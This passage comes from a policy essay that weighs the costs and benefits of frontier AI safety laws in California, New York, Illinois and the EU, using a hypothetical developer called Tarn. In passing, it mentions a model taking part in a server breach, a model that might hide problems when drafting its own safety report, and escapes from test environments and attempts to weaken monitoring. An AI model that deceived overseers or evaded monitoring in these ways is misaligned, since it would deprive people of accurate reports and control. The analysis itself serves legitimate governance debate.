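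In New York, large developers will pay fees to fund the oversight office. No official estimate of the RAISE Act's total cost appears to be public. If the office cost as much as California's two requests and the same number of companies split the cost, each would pay roughly half a million dollars or less.

### European estimates and the 17 per cent figure

The most detailed estimate for general-purpose models comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society is a nonprofit that was campaigning for stricter rules at the time. It costed a demanding draft by the European Parliament, not the final Act, and divided the extra work for each model into three parts:

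- **Internal evaluation:** five additional staff for three months, at San Francisco salaries, for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The time rises to just over five months at 10^26.
- **Outside evaluation:** about €101,000 for the smaller model and €410,000 for the larger one, using prices from comparable industries.
- **Documentation and quality management:** €360,000 for a model of any size.

The total is about €0.8 million for the smaller model, or 1.34 per cent of the investment in it, and €1.4 million for the larger, or 0.07 per cent. The analysis probably overstates the cost of the documents, because it adapts figures from rules for high-risk systems that were stricter than the draft. It may understate the cost of outside evaluation, because no mature market existed to set a price.

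Critics of the AI Act often quote much higher figures. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), for example, repeats an estimate that compliance could make up 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system. That estimate comes from a study of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so it doesn't show that a $1 billion frontier model would need $170 million of compliance work.

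Mueller used that study for a 2021 report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank (*AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*). CEPS (2021), the research institute that had worked on the study, objected that the 17 per cent figure applies only to a company that meets none of the requirements already.

Mueller's estimate of up to €400,000 for a smaller business depends on a similar assumption. He included the cost of setting up a quality management system, while European Commission staff left it out because most companies making AI systems already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Each estimate could be right for a different kind of company. Frontier developers resemble the companies the Commission had in mind, because most already test their models and write up the results.

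### What testing and audits cost

The price of an audit depends on what the auditor has to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that the burden of audits in general is hard to judge without knowing the standards a company has to meet. No auditor is known to have published a price for Illinois's compliance audit, which starts in 2028.

Deep investigations give some idea of the upper end of costs. The examiners of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 in computing credits, plus their own time. The credits alone come close to The Future Society's price for the entire outside evaluation of the largest model.

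Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI uses six people for four months, equivalent to two years of one person's work. The Future Society's highest salary figure, for a specialist who attacks models to find their weaknesses, is about €425,000 a year. At that rate, the pilot would cost about €850,000 in pay. Continuous verification of three major risks, with six specialists on each, would cost about €7.7 million a year per company, before computing and overheads. The FRONTIER Act would require such verification only from developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, so the cost would be roughly half a per cent of their average annual revenue or less.

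Developers may care more about protecting their secrets than about the auditor's fee. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, its access to the internals of the audited model and the number of queries it could make.

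The value of deeper access to a model depended on the task. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the model's internals was decisive when a dishonest developer passed off the answer to one query as the answer to another. Some access to the internals was crucial for detecting lies by language models, but deeper access added little.

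A company could therefore sometimes protect its secrets by paying for more tests instead of opening up its model. Goyal and colleagues ran the first two experiments on small classifiers they had trained themselves, and did not test for dangerous capabilities such as help with pathogens. An auditor of Tarn's filter can't assume the same trade-offs apply.

### Alexander's estimate

The best-known estimate of the overall burden is in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. He calculates how much American safety laws would reduce the country's lead in computing power.

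He estimates the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research at $5 million and $15 million. A company would have to pay higher salaries for the same tests, so he allows $25 million. He expects GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1% to that cost.

People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay. They suggested a total about ten times higher, or 1 per cent of training costs. He adds another 1 per cent for outside audits and chips that report their location, which may be required later. If the United States can train a model 10 times as large as China's best, a 2 per cent increase in costs would reduce that to about 9.8 times on the same budget. He compares this with a projection that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American lead to about 2 times.

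An earlier comparison reached a similar result. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimated that a good set of pre-release tests would cost about $235,000. That was 0.12 per cent of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini and 0.3 per cent of the $78 million for GPT-4. Wilson, who worked for the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called this a rough calculation. Alexander's figure for testing is about 100 times hers, but his training run is also more than 100 times as expensive.

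Most of Alexander's inputs are guesses. He gives no source for the evaluators' budgets, and no newer public figures are available. The audit and chip figure is also a guess, as is the tenfold increase suggested by people he does not name.

His training cost is the easiest input to improve. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier training programme in 2026 and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Some of these figures come from a consultancy and deserve caution, but they are far below $25 billion.

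Part of the gap may come from what each estimate counts. A company can use the same chips for many models, so one training run costs much less than the computing cluster. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates these costs separately and gives $41 million for GPT-4's training run. The Future Society put the investment needed for the same model at €457 million, which includes buying the hardware and a year of staff costs.

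The table shows Alexander's result recalculated with other inputs, counting a euro as a dollar. The $3.3 billion is the yearly average of the $10 billion in AI spending over three years that would make a developer "very large" under the FRONTIER Act.

| Direct cost | Compared with | Share | Share if friction makes it ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $25–75 billion training run | 0.03–0.1% | 0.3–1% |
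| $25 million | $1–3 billion training run | 0.8–2.5% | 8–25% |
| $25 million | $3.3 billion of yearly AI spending | 0.8% | 8% |
| €1.4 million | $1–3 billion training run | 0.05–0.14% | 0.5–1.4% |

The second row probably overstates the burden. Alexander's $25 million pays for a year of testing, which could cover several models, and developers already do much of this work. The last row follows the cost of a single model more closely. Its result is roughly the same as Alexander's 1 per cent, but partly by luck, because both of its inputs are much smaller than his.

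His conclusion about China holds up better than his arithmetic. Even a 25 per cent increase in cost would leave an eightfold lead, if the tenfold lead is real and money is the limit on model size. But a 25 per cent increase would not be cheap, so his tenfold allowance for friction deserves the most scrutiny.

### Krishnan's objection

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan of the blog Strange Loop Canon argues that adding up salaries does not measure the burden of compliance. A company cannot separate evaluators from the rest of its work, he says, because engineers have to answer their questions, wait for their results and sometimes change plans. He calls this "coordination friction" and thinks speed matters more than money, especially if AI systems start to improve themselves.

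His example is Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent. He believes it slows the business by much more than that share. He also expects legal uncertainty to make companies cautious, and doubts that the gifted 22-year-olds AI companies want to hire would be keen on more compliance work.

The Facebook example supports only part of this argument. A lawyer who can stop a product launch may cost the company far more than her salary, so her pay is a poor measure of her effect. But Krishnan doesn't estimate how much the legal department slows Facebook down. Its lawyers also handle privacy, competition, contracts and employment in many countries, while SB 53 is one short statute. Krishnan acknowledges that the department also prevents harm, and that Facebook presumably thinks it worth having.

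He also describes Alexander's estimate as built on the cost of testing, but nine-tenths of Alexander's first 1 per cent is an allowance for complexity, personnel and delay. The two writers therefore disagree about the size of the friction, and neither has measured it.

They disagree less about particular safeguards. Krishnan thinks regulation can help with transparency, whistleblower protection and testing before release. He also writes that most current proposals do not yet seem likely to make the United States as heavily regulated as Europe.

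### What evidence could decide between them

Delay would be the most useful thing to measure. Alexander treats a tenfold lead in computing power as worth one to two years. If that lead grows at a steady rate, a 2 per cent rise in costs sets a developer back by three to six days. A law that delayed each new generation of models by a month would therefore set a developer back several times further than his whole estimate implies. On the same assumptions, a 45-day delay would be like cutting the tenfold lead to between 7.5-fold and 8.7-fold.

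A delayed release does not necessarily delay development, however. If Tarn holds back Tarn 4 for 45 days while reviewers test it, its engineers can still use the model to build Tarn 5. Tarn loses sales during those weeks but may lose little research time. Current state laws tie most of their duties to releases, incidents and calendar dates, so any delays they cause should mainly affect when products appear. Rules that interrupted training would slow research more.

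Companies could record how many days each finished model waits for a compliance document or a lawyer's approval, and how many hours engineers spend answering examiners. If the typical wait were a day or two, Alexander's estimate would look about right. If it were a month, and research stopped during that month, Krishnan would have a strong case. Only the companies would have these records, and they have an interest in the results, but an auditor could collect the records at little extra cost.

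Release dates are public but much harder to interpret. A researcher could compare the time between model releases before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but the law covers only a handful of companies. OpenAI also says it has paused training and held back models for its own safety reasons, and a researcher making a simple comparison would wrongly attribute those delays to the law.

Evidence on hiring is even thinner. A reader replied to Krishnan that the strong AI researchers he knew generally wanted companies to be careful, and that many had moved to Anthropic. This is one person's account of the people he knows. Still, the resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson suggest that weak safeguards may also lead staff to leave.

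### Small developers and revenue thresholds

Fixed costs are a heavier burden for small companies because writing a safety framework takes about as much work at a company with 50 employees as at one with 5,000. In The Future Society's figures, the investment in a model rises 33-fold between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, while the compliance cost less than doubles. A $1 million bill is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 10 per cent for one that earns $10 million.

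California's and New York's thresholds limit this burden. The compute threshold excludes nearly all startups, since training a model above 10^26 FLOP costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The few young companies that have raised that much but still have low sales fall below the revenue threshold, so they need not write a safety framework.

This largely addresses Chamber of Progress's complaint that SB 53 would burden startups with extensive safety plans. The group also objected to a $100 million computing-cost threshold that is not in the enacted law.

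A company that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue takes on most of the law's duties the following year, although its models may be no more dangerous. The revenue threshold also exempts well-funded companies with few sales, however capable their models are. Raising the threshold for audits would exempt more companies, but lowering it would increase demand for auditors, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that too much demand could encourage them to do poor work quickly.

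### Several sets of rules at once

Tarn can reuse one safety framework in all three states, so complying in the second and third takes much less additional work than in the first. The extra cost comes mainly from requirements that differ between states, such as registration, audits and incident reports.

Differences between reporting rules are hardest to handle during an incident. If a model breaks into another company's servers, Tarn's lawyers may have several different deadlines to meet, and they have to decide whether the event fits each definition while they still need the engineers to explain what happened. In practice, they work to the earliest deadline and can reuse much of the first report in the later ones.

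The number of jurisdictions alone would not make the paperwork ruinous. If all 50 states passed similar laws, and each took the 333 hours a year that the Commerce Department's estimate implies, Tarn would need 16,650 hours a year, or about eight full-time employees. At $500 an hour, that would cost $8.3 million, which is 1.7 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

Contradictory rules would be worse. If one state required Tarn to publish test results that another treated as a security risk, hiring more lawyers would not enable it to comply with both. Fifty separate audits, each to a different standard, would also take far more of the engineers' time than fifty copies of one report. A shared audit standard would help avoid this if more states follow Illinois.

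### Could AI do the paperwork?

Several legal scholars expect AI to make compliance much cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier, in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that future systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, suggests that the cost could fall towards zero. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that companies will have to automate compliance, because people cannot check large and constantly changing systems fast enough.

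Small developers could gain the most from automating compliance work because fixed costs burden them most, an imbalance that Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode about the automation paper. A young company could have a model draft its transparency report from test logs, compare three states' incident definitions and track deadlines, and then pay a lawyer to check the result.

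But nobody knows how soon these savings will arrive. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* acknowledges this and that difficult trade-offs remain for now. It also notes that companies often submit inaccurate or outdated data to regulators. Automation could worsen this problem if companies produce longer reports that nobody checks, or reduce it if officials use similar tools to find errors.

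Paperwork is also the smallest of the five costs for a large developer. A model can draft Tarn's report in minutes, but someone still has to decide whether the second pathogen test was hard enough, and Tarn is liable if the report is false. If Tarn has a model write its own safety report, the model might hide something. Investigators of the Hugging Face breach had this problem when they relied on copies of a model that had taken part in the attack. Checking the drafts takes skilled people, who are also the most expensive part of testing and audits.

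## Do the benefits exceed the costs?

The safeguards would cost each developer a few million dollars a year, so they would not have to prevent much harm to be worth the cost. But they can prevent harm only if people act on the information the safeguards provide.

### How information reduces harm

Information about a dangerous model can reduce harm by deterring a company from taking a risk, helping someone correct a mistake in time, letting other companies learn, or helping legislators write better rules.

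Disclosure deters a company only if it fears how someone will respond. Tarn's executives might order a harder pathogen test because they will have to publish a summary of the result. According to Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026), disclosure laws rely on investors and customers who take their money elsewhere, shareholders who demand reform, and a public whose opinion the company values. Attorneys general can also impose small fines. A large developer may worry more about courts, which judge negligence by what precautions were reasonable, not merely by what was common (*Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). After an accident, a victim's lawyer could compare Tarn's published plan with a better one and argue that Tarn should have done more, even if most of its rivals were equally careless.

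Only someone with the power to change a decision, usually the chief executive or the board, can correct a problem early. OpenAI's executives had that power and were warned before the Hugging Face breach, but they kept to the schedule. Public officials could step in when executives do not. Nebhnani, in *Is this the Ceiling or the Beginning?*, wants California's agencies to check companies' reports against independent benchmarks and order more testing where necessary. SB 53 does not let the agencies order anything, and an advocate quoted in the article doubts that they have enough technical experts to judge the reports. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand changes.

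California's officials are not allowed to pass incident reports to other developers, so for now engineers can learn from another company's mistake only if that company chooses to publish it. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI suggest a low-cost improvement, in which governments would promise not to bring antitrust cases against developers for sharing specified kinds of safety information with each other.

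Better rules depend on legislators. Whittlestone (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, warned that without monitoring, AI would catch governments by surprise and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Better rules are the slowest of the four routes but could have the largest effect, because legislators can set limits that disclosure laws do not contain.

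### The break-even condition

The safeguards pay for themselves if their yearly cost is lower than the harm they can be expected to prevent in a year:

yearly cost < fall in the yearly probability of a catastrophe × loss from the catastrophe

Suppose the rules cover six developers and cost each of them $250 million a year, or $1.5 billion in total. A cheaper version costs each developer $25 million a year, or $150 million in total. These inputs are invented, but the costs per developer match Alexander's $25 million figure for testing, with and without his tenfold allowance for friction. The table shows how many percentage points the yearly probability of a catastrophe would have to fall for the safeguards to break even.

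| Yearly cost | $1 billion loss | $100 billion loss | $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | 150 points (impossible) | 1.5 points | 0.15 points |
| $150 million | 15 points | 0.15 points | 0.015 points |

Preventing a $1 billion loss, close to the damage threshold in SB 53, cannot justify the higher cost. Even if such a disaster were certain every year and the safeguards always prevented it, developers would spend $1.5 billion to save $1 billion. Adding 50 deaths, SB 53's other threshold, at $10 million each would raise the loss to $1.5 billion, and the safeguards would still only break even under the same impossible assumption. At the higher cost, the case for the safeguards therefore depends on preventing disasters far worse than the law's minimum. At $10 million a death, a $100 billion loss is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, which a successful attack with an engineered pathogen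 could cause.

A rule also cannot reduce the probability of a disaster by more than the probability itself. If the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster is 1 per cent, the more expensive version cannot break even, because it would have to reduce that chance by 1.5 percentage points. The cheaper version would have to remove 15 per cent of the risk.

Alexander writes that if safety rules halved the chance of a near-term catastrophe and added 1 per cent to training costs, they would probably be worth it. At $250 million per developer, halving the risk is worth the cost if the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster is at least 3 per cent, or if the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster is at least 0.3 per cent. He only supposes that the rules would halve the risk, and gives no evidence that they would.

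Current American laws have a much lower break-even point. If they cost six developers $3 million each per year, they break even if they have about a 1 in 5,500 chance each year of preventing a $100 billion disaster.

The formula leaves out smaller harms that safeguards may also prevent, such as break-ins at other companies, and useful products that they may delay. Some critics would also count losing ground to China as a drawback. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that technical leads disappear within months anyway. On one popular ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. If leads are that short, a little extra speed matters less than critics suppose. However, a short lead could matter a great deal if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly.

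### Why nobody can measure the fall in probability

No AI model is publicly known to have caused a disaster of the size these laws address, so researchers have no past rate to compare with a later one. Waiting for more data would not help much, because a reduction in risk large enough to justify the safeguards' cost could still be too small to distinguish from luck. Suppose the safeguards cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 per cent to 0.85 per cent. That would be enough to justify the cost of the cheaper version if a disaster caused a $100 billion loss, but the expected number of disasters in a century would fall only from 1 to 0.85.

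A comparison group is hard to find too, because the few covered companies sell the same models everywhere.

Counts of events that come before a disaster, such as escapes from test environments or attempts to weaken monitoring, would be hard to interpret, because a new reporting duty should raise the number of known incidents even if the true number falls. More useful measures would be how often a report leads to a repair, how long the repair takes, and whether the same flaw turns up later at another company. These figures would show whether people act on the information, but converting them into a probability of catastrophe would take a lot of guesswork. Studies of pollution audits and data-breach laws show that similar rules changed outcomes in other industries, but not how much AI rules would reduce a risk this rare.

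### Paying for information

The break-even condition is based on how well the safeguards prevent disasters directly. Governments can also value the safeguards for providing information that improves a later, more expensive decision.

Suppose a licensing law would cost the economy $20 billion a year. Legislators think there is a 20 per cent chance that frontier models are dangerous enough for the law to prevent an average of $60 billion of harm a year. Otherwise, it would prevent none. The expected benefit is $12 billion a year, which is less than the cost, so legislators should reject the law if they have to decide now.

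If lawmakers could first find out whether the models were dangerous, they would pass the law only if the answer was yes. That would give a 20 per cent chance of gaining $40 billion a year, or $8 billion a year on average, so perfect information would be worth up to that much.

Real reports are much less reliable. If they reveal the danger in only half of the cases where it exists, and raise a false alarm in a tenth of the cases where it does not, the information is worth $2.4 billion a year. That is more than the $1.5 billion cost of the more expensive safeguards, even if the safeguards never prevent an accident directly.

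Opponents of regulation can also gain from information. If legislators initially estimated the danger at 50 per cent, they would pass the licensing law without waiting. Better information could then stop them from imposing an unnecessary $20 billion burden.

This helps to explain why some sceptics of strict rules support disclosure. Dean Ball was a prominent critic of California's vetoed SB 1047, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Yet in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write that the main task of frontier regulation for now is arguably to reduce uncertainty about the risks. They take no position on which rules should follow, and describe options ranging from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

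But information does not help a legislature that would vote the same way regardless of what was in the reports. It is also less useful if companies write the reports and leave out bad news, because legislators will then miss more of the danger.

### The case for acting early

The International AI Safety Report, quoted in a California State Assembly committee analysis, warns that early measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

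Winter and Bullock propose a way to limit both risks. "Optionality" means keeping choices open, and their argument rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
- Governments will have to oversee a technology of this importance that also has military uses.
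- Building the capacity to do so takes years.

They conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now, but collect information, hire experts and prepare powers they can adapt. If AI progress stalls, most of this preparation will have been unnecessary, but it will have done little harm.

They give examples of rules that aged badly because legislators could not predict the technology. Congress regulated digital home taping in 1992, and personal computers soon made the law mostly obsolete. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model reportedly cost less than $6 million.

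The "radical" part of the proposal is how much they would spend. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of being useless, a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify its cost "a thousand times over". A $150 million measure would then have an expected benefit of $150 billion, so it would have to be worth $3 trillion if it helped. That is conceivable if their first assumption is right, but they do not defend it. Their argument is also about public money, and they accept that harm to innovation still counts, so it does not answer critics who worry about slowing companies down.

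They understate some of the burden. They describe the Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule as requiring roughly one email every few months from each of about five companies, which is far less work than the department expected. But their main argument holds up well even if the burden is larger. A government has reason to want specialists who can understand a report like the one on Hugging Face, even if it doesn't expect a new Industrial Revolution.

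Alexander adds the political argument that small rules now could prevent harsher ones later, because governments overreact after a catastrophe. He thinks even a minor disaster, such as a terrorist group using AI to make a handful of people sick, could trigger an overreaction, and he compares the likely panic to what happened to aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Small rules could have this effect by making a disaster less likely and by giving officials facts and working procedures to rely on when the public demands action. The Hugging Face breach was only a weak test of this, because nobody was hurt and we cannot tell whether SB 53 helped prevent a harsh federal law afterwards. Public pressure is growing. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates, according to Lau and colleagues.

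### Will small rules grow?

Rohit Krishnan, in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, objects that regulations mostly tighten and rarely loosen. He points to finance after 2008, aviation after 2001 and drug approval, where sensible first rules created an apparatus that kept expanding. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* describes most of California's new AI laws as manageable but similarly warns that new rules often "suffocate ideas a little at a time".

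Frontier AI law has grown quickly. Alexander predicted in November 2025 that safety advocates would ask for outside audits next, and Illinois enacted an audit requirement eight months later. California officials have now recommended that the state set baseline standards for safety frameworks. A legislator who votes for a duty costing $3 million should therefore expect later proposals for one costing $30 million.

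But governments do sometimes scale back AI rules. President Trump ended the federal reporting scheme before it was complete, and New York removed its ban on unreasonably risky releases before the ban took effect. Adding rules is also not a mistake if incidents have shown that the first ones were too weak. The objection that rules only accumulate is most serious when governments keep adding them without new evidence or fail to remove the ones that failed.

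An expiry date would directly address that problem. A federal draft that Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would have ended its disclosure and audit duties after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Its block on state laws would have expired at the same time. An expiry date would make supporters show results, but useful rules could lapse because Congress was busy or divided. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

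They also consider the worry that a government with more capacity to regulate will look for reasons to use it. They answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that the powers to collect information and protect whistleblowers are hard to abuse. Most of the safeguards in this field are hard to abuse, but continuous audits are less so, because the officials who approve the tests could gradually turn them into a licensing requirement.

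### Does paperwork replace safety?

A company can complete every required document and still release a dangerous model. The Stanford essay, which favors stricter law, raises this objection. It argues that SB 53 requires companies to describe their practices but not to prove that those practices work, and that such a law would not have prevented Chernobyl but "would have created an appearance of regulatory oversight". It also points out that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash.

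Other critics doubt that people use disclosures. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) cites the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who found that most people can neither understand nor use the mass of information that disclosure laws produce. It also cites Monika Zalnieriute's argument that "transparency washing" helps large technology companies by creating an illusion of change. In *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate* (Munoz, 2025), Hamid Ekbia of Syracuse University calls SB 53 perhaps the best law that could be hoped for in the current climate, but says it places the burden on whistleblowers instead of holding companies accountable.

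*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that advised the state, argues that public information makes accountability more likely because journalists, researchers, campaigners and officials can use it together. It accepts that transparency alone does not repair harm or guarantee accountability.

That reply is stronger for frontier AI than for most consumer products. A warning on a loan agreement fails if ordinary borrowers do not read it, but Tarn's report can be useful if one biosecurity expert reads it and notices that the second test was too easy. The Midas Project needed only a few attentive readers to find a possible breach in OpenAI's framework.

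The objection still applies when the report contains too little detail for an expert to notice anything, or when nobody can make the company respond. Reporting also has a real drawback if Tarn moves testers from the laboratory to the compliance office, because the model then gets less testing and more documentation. Legislators can reduce both problems by requiring test results instead of general descriptions and having an independent party repeat a sample of the tests.

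### Do cheap rules crowd out stronger ones?

Some advocates of stricter law worry that a low-cost law will satisfy the public and leave legislators with no reason to go further. Nebhnani thinks California's disclosure rules will become the limit of regulation rather than a first step unless officials act on the disclosures they receive.

New York's experience gives this worry some support, because California's milder law provided a ready-made replacement for New York's release ban. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reported that late amendments in both states removed powerful provisions on liability, transparency and financial remedies that the sponsors had proposed.

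California is weaker evidence for crowding out, because the governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53. Transformer reported that companies also quietly opposed SB 53, which would be odd if they had all seen it as protection from a stricter law. Illinois has since gone further than California, and California is considering going further too.

According to the ratchet objection, low-cost rules lead to stronger ones, while according to the crowding-out objection, they prevent stronger ones. The events of the past 14 months fit the ratchet objection better overall, with New York as the main exception.

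Winter and Bullock argue that supporters of stricter rules can back these safeguards and keep campaigning for more, since the most ambitious proposals have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. This is persuasive if a law containing the safeguards still allows stricter rules later, but some bills would prevent them.

The clearest example is the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill, Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, citing Wired. If Tarn carelessly used a weak filter and poisoners got past it, the victims could lose their claim because Tarn had published the two documents. Illinois's SB 315 preserves such claims.

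A law that requires disclosure but removes the threat of lawsuits could leave the public less safe than no new law. That threat is one of the main reasons for companies to avoid causing mass harm, as Winter and Bullock themselves argue, so the disclosure duty would have to do a great deal of good to make up for its loss.

Federal pre-emption could have a similar effect by imposing modest national duties while removing the states' power to go further. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The crowding-out objection is therefore a good reason to reject liability shields and broad pre-emption, but not a disclosure law that contains neither.

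### Ranking the safeguards

The table ranks the safeguards by likely benefit for each dollar spent, assuming that legislators design each one reasonably well.

| Rank | Safeguard | Cost | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whistleblower protection for all staff and outside evaluators | Very low | Reveals what managers would rather hide | Managers or officials may ignore the warning |
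| 2 | Incident reports that include serious near misses | Low | Describes real failures that other companies could avoid | Needs an agency that shares the lessons |
| 3 | Safe harbours for independent researchers | Low | Lets more people look for flaws | Researchers see only the public product |
| 4 | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Low | Gives employees and auditors a standard to check | Companies can write vaguely |
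| 5 | Outside judgement of whether safeguards are adequate | High | Finds dangers that the company missed | Few qualified examiners |
| 6 | Compliance audits by an auditor the company chooses | Moderate | Finds broken promises | The auditor has a reason to be lenient |

The case is strongest for whistleblower protection, which costs almost nothing until somebody has something to report. Winter and Bullock write that well-designed protections impose "virtually no positive obligations" on companies, although a few disgruntled employees may bring baseless lawsuits. The case for incident reporting is almost as strong. Its cost rises with the number of incidents, so a careful company pays less, as long as the law also requires companies to look for incidents.

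Outside examination ranks fifth because of its cost, not because it does little. If continuous verification cost six companies €7.7 million each in pay, it would break even by reducing the yearly chance of a €100 billion disaster by about 0.05 percentage points. A government that takes such disasters seriously could reasonably adopt all six safeguards and use the ranking only to decide the order.

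Some evidence supports the ranking of costs, but the ranking of benefits is a judgement, because nobody has measured how much harm any of these safeguards prevents at an AI company. The ranking puts whistleblower protection first, which makes sense if companies usually know about the danger and release the model anyway. A reader who thinks the worst dangers are the ones developers overlook would rank outside examination first instead.

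Ranking the safeguards separately also leaves out how much they depend on one another. Frameworks are more valuable than their fourth-place ranking implies, because audits and employees' reports rely on them.

Ranking the safeguards by political support gives a somewhat different order. Rep. Sam Liccardo said that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Legislators may therefore find it easiest to begin with safeguards from the lower half of the table, and could leave whistleblower protection to a separate bill that has already stalled once.
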